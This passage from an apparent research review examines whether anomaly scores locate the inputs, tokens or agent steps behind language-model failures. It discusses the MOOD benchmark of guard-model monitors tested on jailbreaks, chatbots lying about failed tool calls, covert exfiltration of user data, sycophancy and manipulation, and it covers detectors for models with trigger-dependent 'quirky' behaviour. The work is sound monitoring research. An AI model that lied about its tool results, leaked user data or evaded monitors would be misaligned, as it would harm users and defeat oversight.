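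Trajectory distance ranked two more collections in the wrong order, with an AUROC of 0.467 for toxic online comments and 0.435 for ironic tweets. Of ten other evaluations, five had an AUROC reliably above 0.5 and five were inconclusive. The wrong ordering therefore affects particular kinds of anomaly. Hateful, toxic and ironic texts may use familiar words in familiar ways, and a social judgement or an intended meaning sets them apart.

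Choosing a different score moves the failure to a different dataset, as these length-matched AUROCs show.

| Score | Toxic chats | Jailbreaks | Hateful tweets | Spam | Sports news against world news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.591 | 0.760 | 0.556 | 0.298 | 0.539 |
| Energy | 0.607 | 0.775 | 0.520 | 0.338 | 0.658 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.336 | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.925 | 0.924 |
| Trajectory distance | 0.410 | 0.847 | 0.398 | 0.867 | 0.751 |

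The nearest-neighbour score separated sports from world news well, but it ranked toxic chats as more typical than harmless ones about two times out of three, for an AUROC of 0.336. A developer could raise this to 0.664 by using labels to choose the direction of each score, but the detector would then no longer learn from normal examples alone.

An earlier version of Saghir's paper presented trajectory distance as a detector with an average AUROC of 0.721 over four tasks, compared with 0.611 and 0.524 for two published methods. According to the current version, 0.721 was the figure used to choose the nine features, and the search had picked the more favourable direction for each task. The average is 0.628 when larger distances always count as more anomalous. Reversing the direction turns the current development AUROCs of 0.420 for toxic chats and 0.395 for hateful tweets into the earlier 0.580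 and 0.605.

The earlier version also proposed a "two-pathway framework", in which the vocabulary of the anomalous texts determines whether they can be detected from a static embedding or from the changes between layers. The current version proposes no detector and states that its results do not establish such a role for vocabulary. Its claim about attention is also weaker. The earlier version concluded that several attention-based methods, including CED, perform no better than chance once length is controlled. In the current results, the adapted CED still has an AUROC of 0.828 on matched spam.

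### Unfamiliar proteins and lost predictions

None of these AUROCs compares a score with a model's errors. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) makes that comparison for proteins. When a protein folds, amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up next to each other. Models trained to fill in hidden amino acids can predict many of these contacts from the sequence alone.

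The experiment renamed the amino acids, for example by writing K wherever a protein had A, and used the same substitutions throughout each protein and its relatives. An older type of method predicts contacts from how positions vary together across related proteins. Renaming doesn't change these patterns, so the method's predictions stayed exactly the same.

Renaming amino acids did change the predictions of protein language models. After a random renaming of all 20, the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 still predicted only 1.5% of the contacts it had predicted for the original sequence. When the researchers swapped amino acids only within groups of chemically similar ones, it still predicted 65.5%, though five of the 20 had no similar partner and stayed unchanged. The predictions also became less accurate. In one comparison using ubiquitin, a small protein with a known structure, the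 share of predicted contacts that were real fell from 74% to 5%.

Batra and Keluskar measured unfamiliarity by the fall in the model's log-likelihood per amino acid. Across 144 combinations of protein and renaming, this fall had a rank correlation of −0.70 with the share of contacts that survived. The model usually lost more contacts when the fall was larger, which is a point in favour of whole-input scores.

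However, the likelihood had levelled off by the time a random renaming covered six of the 20 amino acids, when 35% of the predicted contacts remained. Renaming all 20 reduced this to 1.5% with little further change in likelihood. A likelihood threshold therefore could not distinguish a sequence for which the model kept a third of its predictions from one for which it kept almost none. With swaps between similar amino acids, by contrast, the likelihood continued to fall while about two thirds of the contacts remained.

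The type of renaming mattered even after allowing for unfamiliarity. The fall in likelihood alone accounted for 49% of the variation in surviving contacts, and adding the type of renaming raised this to 62%. The number of changes could not explain the difference. In the protein cytochrome c, swaps between similar amino acids changed 76 of 104 positions and left 70% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions left 1.3%.

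Similar swaps did not preserve the contacts in every protein. In protein G, only 7% of the contacts remained after a full set of swaps. The renamed sequences are also far stranger than anything in nature. Real protein families differ from one another in milder ways, so the correlation between likelihood and accuracy could be weaker among them.

### Catching misbehaviour that a classifier has not learned

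A score that measures unfamiliarity can still be useful if it catches failures that other safeguards miss. The MOOD benchmark, from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tests this with guard models, which are classifiers that label a chatbot's conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models are trained on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a kind of misbehaviour that their training data doesn't cover. Any new kind would soon be added to the training data for the next version.

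The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations and left out seven kinds of misbehaviour. In four of the seven test sets, the prompt or situation is unfamiliar:

- jailbreak prompts that get the chatbot to comply with a harmful request
- requests for code, which the chatbot answers with insecure code
- lies about a software tool that failed or did not exist
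- secret use of tools, for example to send a user's data to someone else

In the other three sets, the prompts are familiar but the answers are unusual. The chatbot plans for malicious long-term outcomes, flatters the user at the expense of the truth, or tries to control what the user does. A language model checked samples of the training conversations for the excluded behaviour. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of the sampled conversations, and most of those were false positives.

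The combined monitor raises an alarm if the guard model labels a conversation unsafe or a detector labels it unfamiliar. The researchers tested four types of detector, based on disagreement between several models, perplexity, the model's internal activations (mainly Mahalanobis distance), and instruction tuning. They measured recall on the misbehaviour at a low false-alarm rate on safe conversations like those in training.

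Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised average recall from 39% to 45%. Different combinations of the two gained between 4 and 7 percentage points, more than the gain from using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This is the best evidence among these studies that whole-input scores can help prevent failures, because the test sets contain misbehaviour, not just different text. The gain is still small, and the combined monitor missed more than half of the cases.

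The false-alarm rate is probably higher in practice, because this measurement covers only safe conversations that resemble the training data. A detector of unfamiliar text will also flag harmless conversations that don't resemble it. MOOD includes one set of these, 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The researchers suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data as they turn up, so that the detector stops flagging them.

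One of their examples shows why more such sets would help. Every call to a software tool in the training data succeeds, but in the test a call fails and the chatbot tells the user that it worked. The guard model labels the conversation safe, while the detector flags it because the error message is unfamiliar. But the detector might also flag an honest reply, since it would follow the same message. A set of honest replies to failed calls would show how much of the gain comes from detecting lies rather than errors.

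### Unusual processing inside the model

Some researchers look for anomalies in the model's internal processing because they think this is closer to the cause of a failure than the text is. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Typos and jailbreak prompts activated more features than ordinary text did, including some that had no useful role in processing the prompt.

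The paper uses this increase to measure how far a prompt has shifted from normal, then uses the measure to fine-tune the model so that its features return towards their usual pattern. The fine-tuned model resisted adversarial attacks better and kept its general reasoning ability. This result is more direct evidence than an AUROC that the extra features are linked to failure, but fine-tuning changes much else in a model, so the improvement could have other causes. A high count also doesn't mean that a particular answer is wrong. In the accuracy tests described at the start, a language model still got 80% of the questions right after the researchers added typos.

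Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to models that may reach their answers in an unexpected way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice, but to use a rule of thumb that was right only some of the time if it mentioned Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions that mentioned Alice and then had to recognise the Bob behaviour on harder questions.

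In the original form of this test, a detector could succeed by recognising that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore gave each character 16 names and used new ones in the test. With this change, detection using Mahalanobis distance on the Mistral model became easier on only one task, a type of arithmetic, and much harder on many others. This suggests that the original results depended partly on the names.

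With the new names, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for a Llama model. This detector had access to the unlabelled test questions, and detectors without them did somewhat worse on average. Results varied widely between tasks. For Llama, the average AUROC was below 0.8 on every task outside arithmetic, and often close to chance. The paper tested many combinations of internal features and scoring rules, including sparse-autoencoder features, but none worked for every model and task.

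The study also reported AUROCs separately for questions on which Alice and Bob would give the same answer and those on which they would disagree. For Mistral, the best detector reached 0.926 when they agreed and 0.964 when they disagreed. For Llama, it reached 0.806 and 0.766. The detector was therefore responding to Bob's way of answering, even when his rule of thumb gave the right answer. Such a detector could help a developer find a faulty rule before it causes an error, but it does not reliably show whether a given answer is wrong.

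## Whether unusual tokens are the ones that cause failure

Flagging unusual tokens helps a developer find the cause of a failure only if unusual tokens tend to be the ones responsible. In these invented examples, a classifier has labelled favourable reviews as negative.

| | Causes the wrong label | Doesn't cause it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | "trimuph": correcting it fixes the label | "Oyelaran": changing the surname makes no difference |
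| **Ordinary** | "killer" in "a killer performance": changing it to "superb" fixes the label | "is": changing it to "was" makes no difference |

A detector of unusual tokens would flag both words in the top row but miss "killer". Studies tend to examine one of these combinations at a time, so it isn't clear what share of real failures each accounts for.

### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

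An unusual token is most clearly the cause of failure when it is in the model's vocabulary but almost absent from its training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a separate, smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the first collection but rare in the second gets its own token, but the model learns almost nothing about it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such tokens under-trained. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Including an under-trained token in a prompt can lead to invented or garbled output.

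Land and Bartolo looked for these tokens in the model's weights. In many models, the embedding of a token that never occurs in training stays near its small initial value or shrinks towards zero, so a short embedding suggests that the token was missing from training. They tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that would make the model repeat a normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

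A test of almost the whole vocabulary of the language model OLMo found 191 tokens that the model couldn't repeat. Testing only the 2% that the warning sign marked as suspicious found 175 of them, or about nine in ten. Surprisal should flag these tokens too, because a model learns to give a very low probability to tokens that are never the right prediction.

Whether a token causes trouble depends on the model as well as the string. GPT-NeoX 20B's tokenizer was built from the model's own training data, and only 10 of its 993 suspicious tokens were confirmed to cause trouble. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and had more than 170 confirmed cases. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed case in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both models use GPT-2's tokenizer.

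Newer models still have such tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including versions of Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, and cite reports of similar problems in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They count a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, an average of 15% of a model's vocabulary was faulty. Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The two figures aren't comparable, because a model can miscount the letters of a word it knows well.

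The repair that Tang and colleagues propose is also a good test of whether a token causes a failure. It replaces the faulty token with several normal tokens that spell the same string. The text stays the same, so the right answer can't change. In one example, a model described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", which has its own token, as a game about building forts. Splitting "fortawesome" into normal tokens restored the relevant answer.

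Splitting the faulty tokens into shorter pieces repaired 85% of them across the ten models. However, shorter pieces may also make a word easier to spell or count, so some of the repaired tokens may not have been under-trained. Splitting can also cause failures. When the researchers stopped Qwen3.8's tokenizer from forming the faulty token "rastructure", it could no longer form "Infrastructure" and split that word into three tokens. The model then failed the tests on "Infrastructure", which it had previously passed.

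### One extreme value

A single unusual number can spoil the output for a whole sequence. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to predict whether statements such as "every number in the sequence is positive" were true. The training numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all were between −3 and 3.

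The models did well on new sequences of this kind but failed when a sequence included a number far outside the range. Suppose a sequence contains 70 and −0.5. Not every number is positive, but the model bases its answer almost entirely on the 70 and wrongly classifies the sequence as all positive. Replacing 70 with 0.7 would leave the right answer unchanged and give the model a sequence of the kind it handles well, so the 70 is both unusual and the cause of the failure.

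The cause lies in attention, which uses softmax to turn each token's score into a weight. If the top score exceeds every other score by at least δ in a sequence of L tokens, the top token's weight is at least

1 / (1 + (L − 1)e^(−δ))

For 40 tokens, a gap of 4 guarantees the top token 58% of the weight, and a gap of 8 guarantees 99%. Naim and colleagues say that a gap of about 4 brings the weight close to 1, but this holds only for short sequences. In their models, a larger number has a longer embedding, so an extreme number can easily create a large gap. The other numbers then have almost no influence on the output. The models could still classify each number in such a sequence as positive or negative, so they failed to combine information they already had.

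The same thing happened when the models had to infer a function from examples. For the function f(x) = x, a model received the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. Its predictions for the last four were −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65, although those inputs were ordinary.

Naim and colleagues propose replacing softmax with scaled signed averaging (SSA), which turns a score z_i into the weight

(1 + b|z_i|)^(n·sgn(z_i)) / Σ_k (1 + b|z_k|)^(n·sgn(z_k))

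where sgn(z) is 1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones, and the model learns b and n in training. Positive scores raise the weight as a power of the score, which grows much more slowly than the exponential in softmax. Suppose one token has a score of 9 and the other 39 have a score of 1. Softmax gives the first token 99% of the weight. With b at 1 and n at 2, SSA gives it 100/(100 + 39 × 4), or 39%.

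SSA reduced errors on sequences with extreme numbers, while several existing alternatives to softmax gave no consistent improvement. This supports the explanation, because SSA changes only the suspected mechanism. SSA also lowered the Wikipedia perplexity of a small language model with 114 million parameters from 24.6 to 22.1. The benchmark comparison is less convincing, because the softmax version answered only 38% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, so it may have been an unusually weak baseline.

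The result may not apply to large language models, which process numbers as text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on the task handled large numbers in a sequence.

### Predicting errors on figurative language

In ordinary text, the link between unusual tokens and errors is weaker. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tried to predict language models' errors from the probabilities they give to the input, before they write an answer. The models had to recognise figurative language, such as "Washington" used to mean the US government rather than the city, or an idiom that can be literal in some contexts.

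The study used five datasets. DICE covers idioms, MOH-X and TroFi cover metaphorical verbs, and PUB 14 and ConMeC cover metonymy, in which a word stands for something associated with it. For each token, the researchers calculated four measures:

- surprisal
- entropy
- surprisal plus a penalty for spreading probability over many tokens
- the token's contribution to predicting the next one, log p(x_{i+1} | x_≤i) − log p(x_{i+1} | x_<i)

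They then trained classifiers on examples of right and wrong answers. One version used the mean and maximum of each measure over the sentence. Another added measurements from the figurative phrase, its neighbouring words and the rest of the sentence. The baselines were log-probability, the highest token probability and oddballness.

The table gives F1 scores for two Llama models, with a small neural network as the classifier. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score here is 100.

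| Model and features | DICE | MOH-X | TroFi | PUB 14 | ConMeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, oddballness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion, whole sentence | 41.3 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 66.7 | 45.9 |
| 8 billion, with phrase | 50.0 | 10.5 | 42.1 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| 1 billion parameters, oddballness | 85.3 | 76.6 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 98.9 |
| 1 billion, whole sentence | 84.8 | 71.1 | 89.2 | 78.7 | 98.9 |
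| 1 billion, with phrase | 81.9 | 64.2 | 84.6 | 76.6 | 98.8 |

Measuring the phrase separately helped with the larger model on four of the five datasets. This suggests that the model's errors are related to a particular part of the input. But the datasets already marked the phrases, so the method didn't have to find them.

The high scores for the smaller model are weak evidence of good error detection, because a classifier that always predicts an error has an F1 of 99 if a model gets 98% of its answers wrong. The baselines all scored 98.9 on ConMeC, as this strategy would. Mi and colleagues say that their features help smaller models in particular, but for this model the features did no better than oddballness on any dataset.

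The results also don't show that surprising words caused the errors. For Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, removing surprisal from the features lowered F1 on ConMeC by 10 points, while removing entropy lowered it by 21 and removing the contribution to the next token lowered it by 28. So the model's uncertainty and the links between neighbouring words were more useful than how unexpected the words were. The study didn't replace any words to see whether the answers changed.

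### Typos that do little harm

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) explain in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that changing one character, as a typo does, can make the tokenizer split the surrounding word differently. This disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word does. In their tests, models lost accuracy at similar rates when words were missing, but at different rates when characters were wrong.

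Even so, many typos are harmless. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) inserted, swapped or mistyped letters in questions that a model had answered correctly. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters still answered 87% to 90% correctly, while the smaller Phi-3.5 answered 60% to 72%. Llama-3 made fewer errors even though the edits changed the internal vectors in its last layer about four or five times as much as those in Phi-3.5's.

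The main experiment compared layers within each model, using six kinds of noise that included typos and errors from scanning printed text. It measured two things at every layer:

- how far the noise moved the layer's average vector, using the cosine of the angle between the clean and noisy versions
- how often putting the clean vectors back at that layer corrected an answer that the noise had made wrong, a method called activation patching

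In Llama-3 and Phi-3.5, the two models in the main comparison for which patching was reliable, patching tended to work worse in the more disturbed layers, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. This suggests that the most disturbed layers were not responsible for the errors. In Llama-3, the disturbance grew towards the output, but patching worked best in the first few layers. This may be partly because noise enters with the input, so restoring an early layer stops it before it spreads.

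The result for Phi-3.5 is puzzling because Labiosa and colleagues describe its disturbance as largest in the early layers, where patching also worked best, so a positive correlation would be expected. They also acknowledge that neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. In Gemma-2, where patching was less reliable, the correlation was positive, at 0.39.

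The study also trained small add-on modules called adapters to compensate for the noise at different layers. On school mathematics problems, adapters did the most damage at the layers that the two measures had picked out. An adapter in an early layer changed the processing in every later layer, even for clean text. These results concern layers rather than tokens, but they show that a repair can fail where the deviation from normal is large.

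### Ordinary sentences that lower accuracy

Text can also cause errors without being unusual. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how irrelevant context affects language models. In its main example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". The table shows how different openings changed the logit for "Berlin".

| Text before the question | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
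|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A single word unrelated to the question did little harm. A normal sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as a false statement about the capital. These results come from only one question, but irrelevant material also lowered accuracy on four sets of mathematical, general and medical questions.

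A detector based on surprisal might mark the wrong words here. Each word of the sentence about computers is fairly predictable from the words before it. The subject changes at the start of the question, so "capital" or "Germany" may have high surprisal instead.

Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the harm to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another. When the irrelevant sentence is present, these heads shift some of their attention to it. The logit for "Berlin" falls mainly because the heads then pass on less information from the question. The information they copy from the irrelevant sentence has almost no direct effect on that logit.

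To test this, the researchers stopped about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context when the model chose its next token. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant text and largely preserved the benefit of helpful context. The heads were therefore one cause of the errors, but not the only one. The tests covered only models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

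The definition of a failure-causing token doesn't fit well when an irrelevant sentence causes the failure. Replacing "Computers" with "Telephones" might not help, because the new sentence would be just as irrelevant, but deleting the sentence would remove the problem. A search that only substitutes words could therefore miss failures caused by the presence of extra text rather than its wording.

### Failures with no single culprit

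Some failures don't come from any particular token or passage. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model that handled large numbers still failed on sequences longer than those in its training data. Every number in such a sequence can be ordinary. Shortening the sequence might restore the right answer, but that would be no reason to think the removed numbers caused the failure.

Order can also cause failure. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) examines school mathematics questions that a model originally answered correctly but got wrong when they were reordered without changing their meaning. These failures come from the arrangement, and replacing one word with another wouldn't restore the original order.

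Familiar parts can also form a combination that is absent from a model's training data. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (Bau and Andreas, 2021) gives the example "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". As in the earlier example "The nurses was late", surprisal would mark the later word (here "ate"), although changing an earlier one (the second "pizza" to "dog") would also repair the sentence. The unusual feature is the relation between the words, so it can be located at more than one of them.

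Bau and Andreas tested what language models predict after a common word in an unlikely place. One possibility is that a model relies only on that word, and another is that it ignores the word and relies on the rest of the sentence. The models' predictions were closest to a mixture of the two:

p(next word) ∝ p_rest^λ₁ × p_last^λ₂

Here p_last is the probability of the next word given only the last word, p_rest is its probability given everything except the last word, and the λs set the weight of each. If both weights are 1, a next word with a probability of 0.2 from each source scores 0.04, while one with 0.6 from one source and 0.01 from the other scores only 0.006. The mixture gives higher scores to words that fit both parts of the context. The effect of an unexpected token on a model can therefore be fairly predictable.

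How local a failure is may also depend on the model. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) used activation patching on 60 wrong answers from each of three models, all given after the question was edited without changing its meaning. Patching corrected 43 of the 60 in Llama-3, three in Mistral and none in Qwen2.5. The paper suggests that the edit's effect passes through a narrow bottleneck in Llama-3 but spreads along many routes in the other two. If so, a small edit can cause a failure that has no single location inside the model, even though undoing the edit could repair it.

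### Anomalous steps in an agent's work

The same question arises when a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task in steps such as searches and calls to software tools. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses anomaly scores to find the steps that made a task fail. Its method, OAT, learns only from successful attempts, so training requires no labeled errors.

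OAT represents each step by the average of a language model's internal vectors. A small network learns how these vectors develop over a successful attempt. For a failed attempt, the score of step t is

e_t = ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖²

where h_t is the step's actual vector and ĥ_t is the one that the network reconstructs. A large difference means that the step departs from the pattern of successful work.

The researchers trained OAT on about 80 successful attempts at tasks that required software tools, and tested it on 88 failures. The failures averaged 7.3 steps, of which the researchers had marked an average of 1.6 as contributing to the failure. With a threshold set from successful attempts, OAT had an F1 of 0.435. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.212 and GPT-5 had 0.181 when asked to find the faulty steps. Isolation Forest, which scored each step separately, reached 0.411, so modelling the whole sequence added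 little. Only 44% of the steps that OAT flagged had contributed to the failure.

On a second collection, in which several agents worked together, the labels marked only the first decisive error. OAT's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.584 for GPT-5. The three steps OAT ranked as most anomalous included the decisive error in 45% of the failures.

People assigned these labels by judgement, without changing a step and running the agent again. Under the study's definition, a step contributes to a failure if it contains an error that later steps don't correct and that helps to make the task fail, even if correcting it alone would not have made the task succeed. This definition allows for failures with several causes, but the test can't show that correcting a flagged step would have been enough to change the outcome.

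Yeh and colleagues say that anomaly detection is not the same as causal attribution, because some anomalies are harmless and some harmful errors look normal. They still call anomaly detection an effective substitute for finding likely causes. In some of the cases they examined, OAT missed the original mistake but flagged a later step where the agent acknowledged the failure, so a developer who corrected only that step would leave the original mistake in place.

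Anomaly scores are an attractive substitute for testing causes directly, mainly because they are fast to compute. OAT took about a second per attempt, including the time to compute the vectors, while GPT-5 took about 40 seconds. Testing directly whether a step caused the failure requires correcting that step and rerunning the agent from there, which many systems don't allow. In systems that do, a developer could use the anomaly scores to decide which steps to try first.

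## How to tell whether a location is right

Researchers can test a whole-input score with only one label per input, such as "BBC" or "CNN", but to test localisation they need to know the right position in each input, which is much harder to establish. They can plant an anomaly themselves, ask people to mark the text, or replace a token and see whether the output becomes correct.

### Three kinds of ground truth

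Planting an anomaly gives its exact position with almost no effort. Cao and colleagues knew where every random string was in their text messages because they had inserted the strings themselves. But a detector that finds random strings may not find other anomalies. *DiFA* (2026), which proposes another detector of unusual words, points out that anomalies in text are not limited to predefined kinds of error. Planted strings also test only whether a detector finds unusual tokens, because there is no evidence that the strings made any model fail.

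Researchers can also cause failures deliberately. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark with 12,326 labels for failures by AI agents. Its creators replayed the start of a run, inserted one error and let the agent continue. If the start were not kept fixed, an earlier difference between the runs could explain the failure. Even so, inserted errors may be easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own.

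People can mark natural errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but this takes a lot of work for long tasks. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a program can often check whether an agent succeeded, but finding the decisive error takes an expert.

Scoring against human labels can also favor the wrong method. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study of existing benchmarks in which always naming the last step counted as right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where rerunning the agent could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that you can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. For example, one study lists poor verification as a category of failure but also found it frequently in successful runs.

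Replacing a suspected cause tests it directly. *ReCast* (2026) calls an agent's step a decisive error if correcting its action and rerunning the task from there leads to success. It treats the earliest such step as the root cause, but warns that other steps may contain errors too. Yeh and colleagues object that correcting one step at a time misses failures that several steps contribute to. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values for steps that interact, but has checked them only on artificial examples with known causes. With text, the changed input may itself be OOD.

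### When bad tokens are rare

Even with perfect labels, a detector can look much better than it is if bad tokens are rare. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, five of them bad, and a detector flags 90% of the bad tokens and 5% of the rest. On average it flags 4.5 bad tokens and 49.75 ordinary ones. Its precision is about 8%, so an editor would check about 12 flags for each bad token found.

AUROC is high despite this problem. If each token's score is 1 when flagged and 0 otherwise, AUROC is (0.90 + 0.95)/2, or 0.925. To reach 50% precision, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of ordinary tokens while still catching 90% of the bad ones.

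A precision of 8% is still far better than the 0.5% expected from random flags, so the flags can help narrow a search. Replacing each flagged token takes about 54 tests instead of 1,000, though the search would miss one bad token in ten.

If a single flag stops the system, the threshold has to be even stricter, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the text, as it does with maximum pooling.

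### Alarms before and after a failure begins

An alarm can also be right about a text but come too late to help. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREWARN, an evaluation method that compares each alarm with the onset, the token at which a failure begins. PREWARN concerns tokens that the model generates, but these then become part of the input for the next token.

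De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to loops in which a model repeats a pattern until it reaches the length limit. They gave 3,630 prompts to Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and stopped each answer at 4,096 tokens. Between 3% and 9% of answers in the main test set looped.

Another language model marked the onsets, and people checked every test-set answer that had reached the limit. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the verdicts that an answer had looped, but kept the marked onset in 74% of the confirmed loops for Apertus, 92% for Llama and 87% for Mistral. Only one person read each answer, so these figures don't show how often two people would agree on the onset.

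PREWARN fixes the threshold before the test. If H is the set of healthy validation answers and β the permitted share of false alarms, the threshold is

τ* = min{τ : number of answers in H with any alarm ≤ β|H|}

If β is 5%, the threshold must let at most 50 of 1,000 healthy answers raise an alarm. With that threshold, the test checks whether the first alarm on each looping answer comes before the onset.

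A simple length rule shows why this check is needed. The rule raises an alarm on the last token of any answer that reaches the length limit. Every looping answer reached the limit and few healthy ones did, so the rule's AUROC was above 0.998 for all three models. But the alarm always came after the loop had started, by a median of about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens.

The main monitors were probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. De Negri and colleagues trained them to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before the onset. For looping answers, the table gives the share of first alarms that came before the onset, with β at 5%. Random alarms flag each token with a fixed probability, and the repetition measures count how much of the recent text repeats earlier text.

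| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Length rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best repetition measure | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |

The probes' median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after it began on Mistral. The probes detected at least 99% of loops on all three models, so the Mistral probe is useful for stopping loops but can rarely help prevent them.

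AUROC was a poor guide to which probe would warn. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 versions of the Apertus probe on validation data, once by AUROC and once by warning coverage, the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that a version flagged. They compared both rankings with a ranking by warning coverage on test data. The AUROC ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.33 with the test ranking, so, ignoring ties, it put about two thirds of pairs in the same order. The ranking by validation warning coverage had a τ of 0.94. A high value is less surprising when both rankings use the same measure, but it shows that the differences between probes were stable on new data.

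Warning coverage can mislead too, because a monitor can raise it by flagging more tokens everywhere. Training extra parameters in the layers below the Apertus probe raised the probe's warning coverage from 19% to 52%. It also raised the share of earlier tokens flagged from 6% to 35%, but the share of loops whose first alarm came before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%. Most of the extra flags therefore did little to help locate the start of the loop.

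Length may still explain part of the probes' success. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy answer would have ended, so a probe could do well by recognising late positions. On prompts from sources left out of training, the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

Medical prediction has the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had ordered the first relevant test or treatment. This suggests that its predictions partly reflected clinicians' suspicions.

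### Finding the wrong step in a chain of reasoning

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) trained a probe on a language model's internal vectors to find the first wrong step in the model's reasoning. They labeled every later step as wrong too, because it builds on the error.

On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with marked errors, the probe separated wrong steps from right ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.57 for token entropy. But its accuracy at locating the first error was 34%, compared with 46% for entropy. A probe can get a good AUROC by detecting the steps that follow an error and still miss the step where it began.

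The probe located errors much better than entropy on the other three datasets. But when Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one language model and tested it on another, its AUROC fell from about 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.59. A different version transferred well between models, but it needed the correct step labels at test time.

A score can also predict failure before any visible mistake. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the internal vectors from the first step alone predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as well as those from the full chain. A high score at the first step may therefore reflect a hard problem rather than an error in that step.

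Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define the failing step by what the model can still achieve after it. They took wrong attempts at difficult mathematics problems by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. From various points in each attempt, they had the model write 4 to 16 new continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. If V_t is the chance of success after step t, the best chance still to come is

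V*_t = max_{t′ ≥ t} V_{t′}

The failing step is the first at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. Suppose the chance is 50% before any reasoning and then 40%, 5%, 30%, 0% and 0% after the next five steps. The chance drops to 5% at step 2 but rises to 30% at step 3, so the failing step is step 4. A person checking each step separately might choose a different one, because a model can make a mistake and later correct it.

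Some attempts have no failing step. If the best chance is 0.1 or less from the start, the model probably can't solve the problem. If the best chance stays above 0.1 to the end, another attempt may succeed.

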